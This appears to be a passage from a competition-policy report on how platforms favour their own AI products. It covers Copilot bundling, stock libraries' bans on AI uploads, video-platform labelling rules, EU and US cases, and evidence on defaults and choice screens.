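The remedy would first require Microsoft to remove Copilot from the suite. Microsoft already sells household plans and business suites without the full Copilot, and Word files open just as well in them, so removal looks possible even though Copilot drafts and edits inside the document, while Teams is a separate program with its own window. It would be harder to decide which features the remedy covers, a question that Teams did not raise. If Microsoft added a button that rewrites clumsy sentences and did not call it Copilot, a regulator would have to decide whether it was an AI assistant or a better grammar checker.

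The version of Windows without a media player failed because it cost the same as the version with one, and a small discount on a suite without the assistant may not work much better. Suppose a suite costs €30 a month per employee with Microsoft's assistant and €28 without it, and any assistant costs its maker €8 a month per employee to run. An employer that prefers a rival's assistant then pays at least €36 if the rival covers its costs, so the rival's assistant must be worth at least €6 a month more to the employer than Microsoft's. If the suite without the assistant cost €22, a rival charging €8 could match Microsoft's total of €30, and the employer could choose the better assistant.

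The versions of Copilot differ a lot by this standard. Microsoft 365 Copilot has its own price, so a company that does without it saves the whole amount. Household subscribers in Britain who do without Copilot save about £2 a month, roughly a tenth of what people usually pay for a separate assistant. The household version is more limited than a separate assistant, and nobody outside Microsoft knows whether £2 covers its cost. Copilot Chat is the most similar to Teams, because most business customers get it whether they want it or not and pay no less if they refuse it. A price remedy would have the most effect on Copilot Chat, though a regulator would have to estimate what a free product costs to run.

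Microsoft could also create the price difference by charging more for the suite with Copilot instead of charging less for the suite without it. It did this with its household plans, and customers who wanted Copilot paid the increase.

#### A cheaper suite without access

A company that uses another assistant instead of Copilot still wants it to find information such as what staff agreed in a meeting or who is handling a contract. In many companies, that information is in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's file storage. Copilot gets it through a layer Microsoft calls Work IQ, which links people, documents and conversations. The anonymous provider says that other companies' assistants can use Work IQ only if the customer also has a Copilot licence, and that the ordinary interfaces give them less information, for example about Teams meetings.

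If that is right, the Teams remedy could leave rivals no better off. If a company bought the cheaper suite and a rival's assistant, that assistant would have less information about the company's work. To fix that, the company would have to buy Copilot as well, even though it would use only one of the two.

Microsoft (2026) gave the CMA a different account in June, writing that customers can integrate AI products from Google, Anthropic and others "using the same extensibility points and APIs that Microsoft itself uses". Microsoft also supports an open standard, developed by Anthropic, for connecting AI systems to data. Both accounts could be partly true, since an interface can be open to rivals and still return less information than Copilot gets. The CMA could test this by connecting Copilot and a rival to the same test company and asking both about the same meeting.

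The provider proposes that Microsoft's own AI products should use only the interfaces it offers to everyone. Any defect in them would affect Microsoft too, and no regulator would have to measure whether access was equal. The Commission described the same approach as efficient in a second 2025 decision on Apple, which covers how Apple handles other companies' requests for access to iPhone features. As on Android, the drawback would be some delay to new functions.

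The provider also wants Microsoft to stop presenting Copilot as the default and to stop bundling its AI tools with its business software. The Teams commitments did not go that far, since customers may still buy the suite with Teams. A full ban on bundling would take Copilot Chat away from employers who are happy with it, and would be hard to justify unless cheaper versions and better access had already failed.

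Someone would have to monitor any remedy. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013 because, for a long time, the company had not shown Windows users the choice of browsers it had promised.

### How many people use Copilot

Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that it had 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot. It had more than 450 million paid business seats for Microsoft 365, so about one in thirty included the full assistant. The number of Copilot seats has probably grown since. It doesn't measure use, because some staff with a licence may never open Copilot, while others without one may use the free Copilot Chat every day.

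In October 2025, Microsoft reported about 150 million monthly users across all its Copilot products, including the one for programmers. ChatGPT and Gemini each had several times as many, so being built into Windows and Office has not made Copilot the most popular assistant.

Defenders of Microsoft conclude that bundling does little harm. The think tank ITIF's *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) argues that Microsoft's power through Copilot is not substantial. Copilot's low usage figures count against the claim that rivals are already losing the market. They are weaker evidence about work assistants, because most of ChatGPT's users are not choosing software for an employer. The anonymous provider fears a slower process, in which staff get used to Copilot Chat before their employer has compared alternatives, and the employer then upgrades to the paid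 version. Microsoft has not published how many customers upgrade this way, and that figure would help the CMA more than the total number of users.

Usage also gives Microsoft data. Since 24 April 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, has trained AI models on what individual users of its coding assistant type and receive, unless they opt out. The provider says rivals do not appear to get equivalent data. GitHub does not train on business customers' conversations, and the makers of other popular coding assistants have many users of their own to learn from.

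### The wider investigations

Britain has gone furthest, with the CMA proposing in October 2026 to give Microsoft the same "strategic market status" that Google has in search. According to *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026), the CMA will examine whether bundling puts customers off buying alternatives and whether other AI providers have a "level playing field" against Copilot. The consultation has ended, and the final decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

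The proposal covers five kinds of software, from Windows to databases. Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*, a law firm's note, explains that the investigation covers the Copilot features available with the Office programs, but only for business and public-sector customers. Household plans are left to consumer law. Designation would not change anything by itself. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that possible follow-up work includes AI features in office software, and that Google cited the Teams remedy as a precedent for acting quickly.

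Microsoft argues that it faces strong competition in all five areas and that AI is increasing that competition, since small teams can now build tools that rival established products. It adds that Google, Amazon and Salesforce also build AI into the software they already sell. Google did add Gemini to its office suite in January 2025, and raised the price. But the popularity of ChatGPT mostly shows that Microsoft lacks power over assistants, while the CMA's case rests on Microsoft's power over office software. The anonymous provider cites an estimate by the market research firm Gartner that Microsoft has a 77% share of online office suites for companies. ChatGPT would weaken that position only if companies began to do without Word and Excel. The provider thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, because staff know the programs, clients send files in those formats and contracts usually run for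 at least three years.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, has been investigating Microsoft since late 2024. Press reports in February 2026 said that it had asked competitors about how Microsoft licenses its software and bundles AI with Windows and Office. The commission has not announced a case.

The European Union has fewer legal tools for Copilot than for Gemini. The Commission has designated Windows under the DMA, so Microsoft has to let people uninstall the Copilot app and give rivals the same Windows features that Copilot uses. Microsoft seems to have adapted its plans to Europe, since it excluded the European Economic Area when it announced in September 2025 that it would automatically install the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on computers with the Office programs. But office suites are not among the DMA's ten categories, so these duties do not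 cover Copilot inside Word or Outlook unless the Commission designates it as a virtual assistant. Otherwise the Commission would need a new Article 102 case like the one on Teams, which took five years from Slack's complaint to the commitments.

Germany's competition authority could act sooner. In September 2024 it decided that Microsoft is of "paramount significance" across markets, which under German law lets the authority forbid certain conduct, including self-preferencing, without first proving dominance in a particular market. The decision covers the whole company, including Office, but the authority has not yet used it against Copilot.

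## Upload rules for AI-generated images and video

The owner of a picture library or video site can use its upload rules to favour its own AI generator. It can also put that generator beside the upload button, much as Microsoft controls which assistant appears beside a customer's document.

Rules much milder than a ban can steer creators toward a platform's own AI tools. Suppose a creator earns $3 per thousand views, so a typical clip with 100,000 views brings in $300. If the platform recommends clips from outside generators less, and they get a fifth fewer views, the same clip earns $240. If both tools cost the same, the outside one must then be worth $60 more per clip for the creator to choose it.

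### Shutterstock, Getty Images and Adobe Stock

Outsiders can see a ban more easily than a change in recommendations, and stock-image libraries have the clearest bans. These companies license photographs, illustrations and video clips to advertisers and publishers. Much of their material comes from outside photographers and artists, called contributors, who earn a royalty when a customer licenses their work.

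Getty Images stopped accepting AI-generated work in September 2022 and said it would remove earlier submissions made with tools such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, according to Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content*. Contributors could still submit 3D renderings and use editing programs such as Photoshop. A year later, Adobe built its generator, Firefly, into its design programs, and Getty told a contributor by email that the ban covered those tools too (PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI* (2023)). Getty launched its own image generator a few days after that report.

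Shutterstock announced its generator in October 2022 and refused AI-generated work from contributors. When a customer generates an image, Shutterstock adds it to the library for other customers to license. A contributor who makes a similar image with Midjourney cannot sell it there. Shutterstock acknowledges to contributors that this "may seem contradictory".

Adobe Stock accepts AI-generated work and does not require contributors to use Firefly. Contributors must tick a box to label it as AI-generated, whichever tool they used (Adobe's *Submit generative AI content*). Under Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, they also need a signed release from any identifiable person the work portrays, even if they only named that person in the prompt.

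| | Shutterstock | Getty Images | Adobe Stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI work from contributors | Refused | Refused, including work made with Firefly | Accepted if labelled |
| Own generator | Yes, with outside companies' models | Yes | Yes, Firefly |
| Can other customers license the generator's images? | Yes | No | If a contributor submits them |
| Main stated reason | Ownership, and payment of artists | Copyright in the images and in the training material | Artists should earn from the new tools |

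### How far the stated reasons go

Shutterstock argues in its *Content Policy Updates* that contributors must own what they submit, and that no individual can own an image from a model that draws on many artists' work. The same argument applies to images from Shutterstock's own generator, which it licenses anyway. However, Shutterstock knows how its own images were made and can decide to bear the legal risk. Shutterstock (2026) promises customers indemnification (cover against legal claims) "backed by human review" for AI-generated content.

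Adobe handles the same uncertainty by requiring contributors to guarantee that they hold all the necessary rights. It also forbids prompts that mention artists or fictional characters unless the contributor has the legal rights. Its policy shows that a large library can accept outside AI work, although a contributor's guarantee is worth little if they could not pay a claim.

Shutterstock's other argument, about payment, is stronger. It licensed its library to OpenAI for training, and it pays contributors through a fund for that use and for sales of images made with Shutterstock's generator. When someone uploads an AI image made elsewhere, Shutterstock usually cannot tell which model made it or whether the artists whose work trained that model were paid.

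That would justify a narrower rule, under which libraries accepted work from any generator whose maker could show that it had licensed its training images. Adobe promotes Firefly as such a generator, but Getty's ban names it. Getty could point to Bloomberg's April 2024 report that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some by Midjourney.

The payment argument has also weakened for Shutterstock since June 2026, when it introduced a system that sends each customer's prompt to whichever of several models suits the task. Shutterstock calls these models "leading" but does not state that they were all trained on licensed images. If some were not, Shutterstock is selling the kind of image it refuses from contributors.

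Getty's conduct fits its stated reasons better. It imposed the ban a year before it had a generator to protect, and in early 2023 it sued Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, for using its pictures in training. When Getty launched its own generator, it said it would keep the resulting images out of its library, as it does with other AI-generated images.

Contributors have suspected a commercial motive at Shutterstock. In *Photo post processing with AI tools*, a thread on Adobe's user forum, RALPH_L (2023) quoted a rejection notice in which Shutterstock gave ownership as the reason. Another user in the thread thought Shutterstock simply did not want competition for a service it sold itself. That is a guess on a rival's forum, but it is plausible because Shutterstock adds its own generator's images to the library.

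A library may have a commercial reason to refuse AI uploads even if it has no generator to protect. A competitor of Shutterstock and Getty reported that AI-generated items made up about 70% of its library but only 9–10% of downloads. On those figures, customers downloaded the average conventional item more than 20 times as often as the average AI item. A library that accepts everything has to store and check many pictures that few people want. Shutterstock and Getty also sell their collections to AI developers as training data, and AI-generated pictures could make those collections less valuable.

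Among other libraries, Pond5 refuses AI uploads for the same reasons as its owner, Shutterstock. DepositPhotos refuses them to protect customers from copyright claims. MotionElements' *Policy on AI-generated content and contributor accounts* allows contributors to submit AI work but requires them to keep it in a separate account.

Adobe's *Generative AI FAQ* presents the policy of accepting AI-generated uploads as a way for artists to earn royalties, but Adobe also has commercial reasons for it. Adobe sells software that artists use to generate images, and it has used its library to train Firefly, so each accepted upload could help its own model.

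### What the British merger review examined

In January 2025 Getty agreed to buy Shutterstock. The CMA's *Phase 1 Full text decision* (2025) found a realistic prospect that the merger would substantially reduce competition in stock content worldwide. After a longer investigation, the CMA reversed that finding, mainly because it expected Adobe and the makers of AI generators to compete increasingly strongly with the two companies.

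The CMA's final report, *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), examines the two libraries' AI generators, but its chapter on stock content does not discuss their bans on AI uploads. Its survey of the companies' British customers still helps in judging those bans. It found that 44% had used Adobe's programs to create AI content in the past year. Only 24% of Shutterstock's customers had used Shutterstock's AI tools, and practically none of Getty's had used Getty's. Offering a generator alongside a large picture library, and excluding outside AI work from that library, had not won either company much of the market.

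The CMA also considered whether rival generators depended on the two libraries for training data. It found that the libraries were important suppliers, but received no compelling evidence that continued access to their pictures would be essential.

In the CMA's *Contributor responses to the interim report* (2026), one contributor argues that the authority considered the customers who buy pictures but neglected the people who supply them. Contributors need several competing libraries to get fair terms, and a merged company would have controlled far more of the places where they can sell. An upload ban affects them directly because it determines which of their tools they can use to earn money.

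The two companies have more than 1.5 million contributors, and the CMA received 17 such responses. It considered them to the extent that harm to contributors might also harm customers, and decided that the other evidence outweighed them.

The CMA had approved Getty's merger with Shutterstock on condition that Shutterstock sold its news and celebrity picture business, but Getty terminated the merger agreement in July 2026, according to the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026).

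### Could a stock library be dominant?

A case under Article 102 would naturally start with the companies' shares of worldwide revenue from paid stock content, which the CMA published as ranges for the first nine months of 2025.

| Company | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Shutterstock | 30–40% |
| Getty | 20–30% |
| Adobe Stock | 20–30% |
| Getty and Shutterstock combined | 60–70% |

Dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% market share, so neither Getty nor Shutterstock is a strong candidate alone. Together they would have been, but their combined share overstates their power because it leaves out AI-generated content, which the CMA considered part of the market, and counts only a fraction of the stock content people use through the design program Canva.

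An authority could instead define a market in which libraries compete for contributors' work. But a contributor with AI images to sell can go to Adobe Stock, which is about as large as Getty. It would also be hard to show that the bans foreclose the makers of generators, because customers can use Midjourney or ChatGPT without going through a library. The CMA cleared the stock business partly because the makers of generators were doing well without a library.

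The DMA does not apply to Getty or Shutterstock. Each had worldwide revenue of about £750 million in 2025, far below the law's threshold of €7.5 billion in the EU alone.

### YouTube and Instagram

The largest video and social platforms have not copied the libraries' bans. YouTube belongs to Google, which makes the video generator Veo. In September 2025, YouTube began adding a version of Veo to its tool for making Shorts, which are short vertical videos. Creators can generate a clip there and post it without leaving the app. With another company's generator, they have to make the clip elsewhere, save it and upload it. The built-in tool saves time for people who would otherwise not make AI video, and it gives Veo a place in the app that no rival can get.

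In March 2024 YouTube began requiring creators to disclose realistic videos that they had altered or generated with AI. YouTube's own generator adds the disclosure automatically, but creators who use outside tools must add it themselves. Viewers see the same kind of label in both cases, but only users of outside tools risk a penalty for forgetting it. YouTube warned that it could remove videos or stop paying creators who repeatedly failed to disclose.

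Automatic labelling can also put the in-house tool at a disadvantage if viewers avoid labelled clips. A Veo clip made in the app always gets a label, while a clip from an outside generator may go without one if its creator does not disclose that it is AI-generated and YouTube does not detect it.

Meta announced in February 2024 that it would label AI images on Instagram and Facebook by looking for the markers that generators put into their files. It expected to recognise images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock, and it already labelled images from its own generator. The policy treats in-house and outside tools alike in principle, but it depends on outside companies adding markers and on the markers surviving, which they often don't when someone takes a screenshot.

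Detection can also label the wrong images as AI-generated. In 2024 photographers complained that Instagram had put a "Made with AI" label on real photographs after minor retouching in Adobe's programs. Meta changed the wording to "AI info". For a while the error affected people who used another company's tool, though nothing suggests that Meta meant to harm Adobe.

Upload rules can disadvantage outside AI generators without mentioning AI. In 2021 Instagram told creators that it would be less likely to recommend videos with another app's visible logo, mainly to discourage people from reposting TikTok videos. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in 2025, it put a visible watermark on the clips. Applied literally, Instagram's rule would make it less likely to recommend these clips than clips from Meta's own tool, which would carry no rival's logo.

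None of these rules ranks in-house clips higher in recommendations, and YouTube told creators that disclosing AI use would not limit a video's audience. But published rules are weak evidence of what a recommendation system does. A proper test would compare many pairs of similar clips posted from similar accounts, with one clip in each pair made by the platform's generator and the other by an outside tool. It would also have to control for quality, because people may watch Veo clips for longer simply because the clips are better. The platforms already have the data for this comparison, while outsiders would have to collect it clip by clip.

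### Would the EU's ranking rule apply?

If a test showed that YouTube recommended clips made with Veo more than similar clips made with other tools, Article 6(5), the DMA's ranking rule, would not cover this on a literal reading. The rule applies to video-sharing sites and social networks as well as search engines, and the Commission has designated both YouTube and Instagram. But it protects rivals from a gatekeeper that favours products "offered by the gatekeeper itself", and a creator's holiday film made with Veo is the creator's product.

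The Commission could argue that Veo is the real beneficiary, since creators would learn to use the tool that gets them more views. That argument fits the purpose of the rule, but it fits less well with the test in the July 2026 decision on Google Search, where Google's service and similar services from other companies all had to appear on the results page. YouTube viewers see clips and seldom know which generator made them. The argument would be easier to make if YouTube promoted a feed or a row of clips under Veo's name.

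Placing the generator beside the upload button raises a different difficulty. Veo is Google's own product, but the button is part of a tool for making videos, and that tool includes no rival generators for Google to rank below Veo.

A professional creator on Instagram could also argue that a rule demoting posts made with outside generators breaches the duty of fair access in Article 6(12). That duty does not cover video-sharing sites, so the creator could not use it against YouTube.

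The authority could still use Article 102 against both companies if it can show that they are dominant. The closest precedent would be the Google Shopping ruling, so a company that makes an AI generator would have to show that it depended on the platform, as the comparison sites did. Midjourney would struggle to show this, but a start-up whose only product makes short clips for YouTube might succeed.

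The Digital Services Act may offer a simpler route. It requires platforms to state in their terms the main criteria they use to recommend content. If one of YouTube's main criteria were which AI generator made a clip, and YouTube kept this secret, a regulator could act without deciding whose product the clip was.

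## What the cases share and where they differ

No authority is known to have brought a case over upload rules for AI-generated media. The other ways of favouring an in-house AI product have all led to investigations or lawsuits. The table gives the time from the start of the conduct to the first binding order. For the two decisions under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the count starts on 7 March 2024, when the law's duties began to apply to Google.

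| Platform | Favoured product | Channel | Legal tool | Conduct to order | Remedy | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp (EU) | Meta AI | Access terms | Article 102, interim measures | 8 months | Free access on the old terms | In force, main case and appeal open |
| Android (EU) | Gemini | Access to phone functions | DMA, specification decision | 28 months | The same functions for rivals | Due by August 2027, court challenge open |
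| Google Search (EU) | Shopping, hotels and seven other services | Ranking | DMA, finding of breach | 28 months | Equal prominence, €460 million fine | Results page changed, AI answers undecided |
| Google Search (EU) | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Use of publishers' pages | Article 102 | No order | None yet | Open since December 2025 |
| Other companies' phones and browsers (US) | Google Search, with limits extended to Gemini | Paid defaults | Sherman Act | Over 10 years | One-year contracts, no link to other Google apps | Appeals by both sides |
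| Microsoft 365 (Australia) | Copilot | Bundling | Consumer law | No order after 25 months | Refunds that Microsoft offered | In court |
| Microsoft 365 (EU) | Teams | Bundling | Article 102, commitments | 8 years | Cheaper suites without Teams | In force until 2032 or later |
| Siri on iPhones (US) | ChatGPT | Contract | Sherman Act, private suit | No order | None | Apple settled |

No authority or court in these cases has made a final ruling that a company broke competition law by favouring an AI assistant. Regulators have so far acted on forecasts about AI and on findings about other products. The WhatsApp order is based on a provisional finding, and the Android decision does not allege a breach. The fine over Google Search concerns older services such as hotel listings, and the American judgment concerns contracts for Google's search engine.

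### Speed and placement

The European Commission specified Google's duties on Android less than six months after opening proceedings, but took 28 months to decide the ranking case. However, the Commission expects Android users to benefit only from July 2027, whereas Google changed its European results page within seven weeks of the ranking decision.

The WhatsApp order gave Meta five working days to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). That was realistic because Meta only had to return to terms it had applied a few months earlier, while Google has to build interfaces that outsiders have never had. An authority can restore access that a platform has recently withdrawn much more easily than it can create access that never existed.

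Most of the remedies do not restrict built-in placement. WhatsApp still has its Meta AI button, Gemini is still built into Android, and Microsoft can still sell its office suite with Copilot included. The main exception is Google Search, where a rival comparison site now gets the top position for some queries. The American judgment also limits the placement Google can buy on other companies' devices, but not the placement it gives its products on its own devices.

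Regulators have a practical reason to prefer access orders, which open platforms to rivals without taking a familiar feature away from users. But access may not change much if people mostly use whatever the platform shows them first.

### Does steering change what people use?

The best field evidence comes from search engines and browsers. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 American desktop users in spring 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Of these, 1,461 met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96% of participants used Google for most of their searches. The researchers divided the Google users at random into groups, including these:

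| What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a default and showed them how to set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was still 46% after two months |

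Asking people to choose a search engine had almost no effect because most of them thought Google was better, and few had used Bing much. People who spent two weeks with Bing rated it more highly afterwards. Among those who then kept it and answered an exit survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected.

When the researchers asked people in the group with the two-day offer why they were still using Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. A default therefore introduces people to the owner's product and, through inertia, keeps some who would rather use another.

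Many users were also close to indifferent between Google and Bing. An offer of $1 for two weeks raised Bing's share to 31%, but even $25 raised it only to 74%, so about a quarter of Google users either strongly preferred Google or did not want to take part.

The researchers then built a statistical model from these results and simulated several policies.

| Policy for desktop search | Change in Bing's share | Effect on users |
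|---|---|---|
| A choice screen when people install Chrome | +1.3 points | Small gain |
| Bing as the default in every browser | +39 points | Loss worth $73 a year each |
| Bing as the default at first, then a choice screen | +15 points | Almost none |
| No inertia and accurate beliefs about quality | +13 points | Gain worth $6 a year each |
| Google's search and click data shared with Bing | Almost none | Almost none |

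The delayed choice screen looks best, because people try the alternative before they decide. But a government would have to make everyone start with a search engine that most people like less, and nobody has tried the policy in a real market.

The result on data sharing is relevant to the Commission's order that Google share its search data from January 2027. With Google's data, Bing's click rate on new queries would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%, too little to attract many users. A much smaller search engine would gain more than Bing, which already has a lot of data, because each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount on the curve the researchers estimated. They call this part of their work speculative.

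The study is also limited to desktop computers, and its participants were paid survey-takers who were younger and better educated than American adults in general. Microsoft supplied search records, three authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had been a litigation consultant for Google.

#### Why browser choice screens look more effective

In March 2024 the DMA began to require iPhones and Android phones to show EU users a choice of browsers. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compares daily use of Firefox in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 others from 2022 to 2025. From the fifteenth month after the change, Firefox use was 113% higher on Apple's system and 12% higher on Android than it would otherwise have been.

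The difference probably comes from how the two companies carried out the rule. Apple showed the screen to existing users when they opened Safari, later removed the "Not Now" button, and put the chosen browser in Safari's place on the home screen. Google showed the screen mainly on new or reset phones, and Chrome usually kept its place on the home screen even when the user chose another browser. The researchers estimate very roughly that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw a screen.

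These effects seem much larger than those in search. *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (Vasquez Duque, 2026) finds that choice screens typically shift market shares by less than 2%. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that changes to the default on Android cut Google's search share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area.

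Both sets of results can be right, because a small browser can double its share while the market leader's barely falls. If a browser has 1% of the market, a rise of 113% takes it to about 2.1%. That is a large gain for the browser's maker, but the leader loses little more than one percentage point. Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily users on Apple's system across the whole EU during the study. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the authors. The data don't show which browsers lost users.

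Local alternatives matter too. Decarolis and colleagues found that similar measures reduced Google's market share by more than ten percentage points in Russia and Türkiye. Russia used a choice screen, as Europe did, according to an earlier VoxEU summary of the research. But Russian users had a strong local search engine, Yandex, and Europeans had nothing comparable.

#### Moving results on a page

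A platform can also steer people by reordering results, without changing any default. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Measuring performative power of online search* describes a browser extension that researchers used to test how much a result's position affects clicks. According to *An engine not a camera* (2024), the paper on this experiment, position matters more when a query has many possible results.

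Allcott and colleagues secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page for some of the people they paid to use Bing. People rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's share fell by only about 3.4 percentage points, and the true effect could be anything from zero to about nine points.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a search engine's owner can move a rival's result down the page and divert clicks from it without losing many users. This supports the concern behind the EU's ranking rule, because the risk of losing users would do little to deter the owner from demoting rivals.

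#### What carries over to AI assistants

A built-in assistant gives people a chance to try the product and a reason not to look further, which is roughly what the researchers paid $10 a person to achieve. The effect should be strongest where people know little about the alternatives. They are much less likely to know about a start-up's assistant than about ChatGPT, which most people interested in AI have already heard of.

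A default matters less for assistants than for search engines because people can easily use ChatGPT for one task and Gemini for another. In the search experiment, only 6.6% of users did more than a tenth of their searches outside their default engine. But an assistant that remembers past conversations is harder to leave than a search engine, and the researchers found that switching search engines took negligible effort.

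The browser study suggests that any choice screen for assistants should be shown to existing users, and that the assistant they pick should take over the built-in assistant's button or key. EU law does not require such a screen yet, because the Commission has not designated any virtual assistant. The European search figures support Judge Mehta's doubts about choice screens, though the later Firefox results suggest that a well-designed screen can help a small company.

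### What the user numbers can show

OpenAI, which has no phone operating system of its own, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, presumably almost all of them on ChatGPT. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

These two figures measure different things. Suppose 500 million people open an app every week and another 500 million open it once a month. The app has a billion monthly users, but only about 625 million people use it in a typical week. Gemini could therefore be well behind ChatGPT even though the two totals look similar.

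Both companies announced a billion monthly users in August 2026, though Ramzanali and Thayer say outside data suggest ChatGPT may have reached that number in June. Monthly users can't be fewer than weekly users, so OpenAI's September figure for weekly users implies at least 1.2 billion monthly users. Either its user base grew by a fifth in about two months, or OpenAI counted users differently in the two announcements.

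ChatGPT's success shows that a company can reach a billion people without owning a phone operating system. But ChatGPT arrived in 2022, when few people had used anything like it, and a start-up that launches an assistant today has to persuade people who already have one. ChatGPT might also have grown faster with Gemini's place on Android.

Gemini's growth is equally hard to interpret, because it got better placement and a much better model in the same year. Meta AI and Copilot also had prominent places on large platforms but were much less successful, so placement alone does not make an assistant popular.

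Google does better with consumers than with developers. Ramzanali and Thayer cite an estimate that Google received 21% of what developers paid for access to AI models in December 2025, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88%. Developers choose a model without a default button in front of them, so the gap may be a sign that Google's distribution helps it with consumers. But developers also want different things from a model, such as skill at writing code.

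Comparing growth across phones would be more useful than any of these totals. Google could compare how Gemini use grew in the same country and months among Android users, who find it built in, and iPhone users, who have to install the app. Both groups got the same new models, so faster growth on Android would suggest that placement contributed. The groups differ in income and habits, but those differences predate the new models, and a researcher could allow for them.

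### The efficiency defence

Defenders of integration accept that placement can help a product, but they argue that users gain from it and that a ban would protect the market leader. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes this case most fully.

A platform owner can use another company's AI or build its own. Using another company's AI is quick, but it makes the owner depend on a supplier that may become a competitor. Building its own is slow and expensive, and makes more sense if the owner can offer the result to people who already use its products. Owning both the platform and the AI also brings the usual savings, such as one profit margin instead of two.

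ICLE argues that one company is less likely to capture AI permanently than it was in search or social networking, because users gain little from other people using the same service and investors keep funding new companies. Even an entrant that fails can put pressure on the leader. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 86% in the year to March 2025 to about 65% in January 2026.

On this view, Google, Meta and Microsoft are challengers that use their platforms to catch up with OpenAI. Judge Mehta reasoned similarly when he wrote that he would "not hobble Google's competitiveness" by banning it from favouring its own AI, since its competitors all favour theirs. ICLE accepts that authorities should act when conduct demonstrably shuts rivals out, but objects to presuming that integration is harmful.

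#### How the defence fits the cases

Convenience is a better defence for adding an assistant than for excluding one. Asking Meta AI a question inside WhatsApp is just as convenient whether or not users can also message ChatGPT there, so Meta needed a separate reason for its ban.

The argument about profit margins has limited force because WhatsApp, Google Search and the basic versions of most assistants are free. Microsoft does charge for its household plans, and the version with Copilot is a bargain for people who wanted an assistant anyway. People who didn't want one gain nothing and pay more unless they find the cheaper plan.

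A platform can also integrate a model that another company owns. Contracts put Google's model in Siri and Anthropic's in Copilot, although each platform owner still decides which outside models to include.

The defence is more persuasive on phones, because access rules can delay a product or keep it from users altogether. Scott Morton reports that in June 2026 Apple announced a delay to the new Siri in the EU because of the DMA. The Commission had reportedly told Apple that it must give rivals equivalent access if it launched there. The delay is a real loss for European iPhone owners, but Apple could have launched Siri with access for rivals, so the delay is due to Apple's own choice as well as the law. Scott Morton thinks Apple may lose customers to Android if it holds out.

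Google makes a similar complaint about search, objecting that changes to its results would serve "a few self-interested complainants" at the expense of European users (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Users obviously gain from a short factual answer at the top of the page, but the gain is less obvious when Google puts its own hotel listings above those of a comparison site that might have better offers.

ICLE's market figures also stop in January 2026. Seven months later, Gemini had caught up with ChatGPT in monthly users, according to the companies' own announcements. This weakens the argument that Google needs to use its platforms to catch up. It also supports ICLE's broader point that leadership in AI can shift quickly, though here it shifted towards the company with the most platforms.

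### Too late, or mainly for other giants

Other critics think the remedies are too weak and come after the damage is done. Ramzanali and Thayer want a break-up because they argue that fines and data sharing have failed in earlier cases against Google. They point out that Google invests in Anthropic and sells computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it profits even if one of them beats Gemini. A rule about placement would not affect those profits.

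A break-up would remove the motive for favouritism, since a separate Android company would have no Gemini to promote. But that company could still sell the default position to the highest bidder, which might be Google. A break-up would also be slow, and neither the American case against Microsoft nor the one over Google Search has led to one.

The Google Android case took eight years from the Commission's decision to a final ruling, which supports the critics on timing. Scott Morton notes that Google still faced rivals such as Yahoo and Bing when it signed its first exclusive search contracts, so lively competition in AI today does not guarantee competition later. Hausfeld reports that Ribera gave the same reason for the WhatsApp order, citing "lessons learned" from markets where authorities had moved too slowly.

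ICLE replies that acting too early is just as dangerous as acting too late, but the danger of acting too early depends on the remedy. If the WhatsApp order turns out to be a mistake, Meta can close the interface or charge for it again, and will have lost some fees and some exclusivity. A start-up that has closed for lack of users will probably not come back. Uncertainty about the market is therefore a better argument against a break-up, which would be hard to reverse, than against a temporary access order.

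The other complaint is that the remedies mostly help companies that are already large, as Meta said of OpenAI's free access to WhatsApp. On paper, a small European developer has the same rights to WhatsApp, Android's functions and Google's search data, but it may not have the staff to use them.

Access orders are useful even when they help a giant such as ChatGPT, because it is the rival most likely to make Google improve Gemini or keep it cheap. But access matters more to assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which, as ICLE itself notes, have no distribution channels of their own. If authorities want more than two or three strong assistants, they could judge an access order by how many small developers use it.

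Regulators could in theory act earlier by reviewing mergers. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes the chipmaker Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for almost $13 billion. Critics fear that Nvidia would steer developers towards its own chips. Hugging Face's annual revenue is about $150 million, below the EU's usual threshold for reviewing mergers, so the Commission may have no simple way to examine the deal before any favouritism begins.

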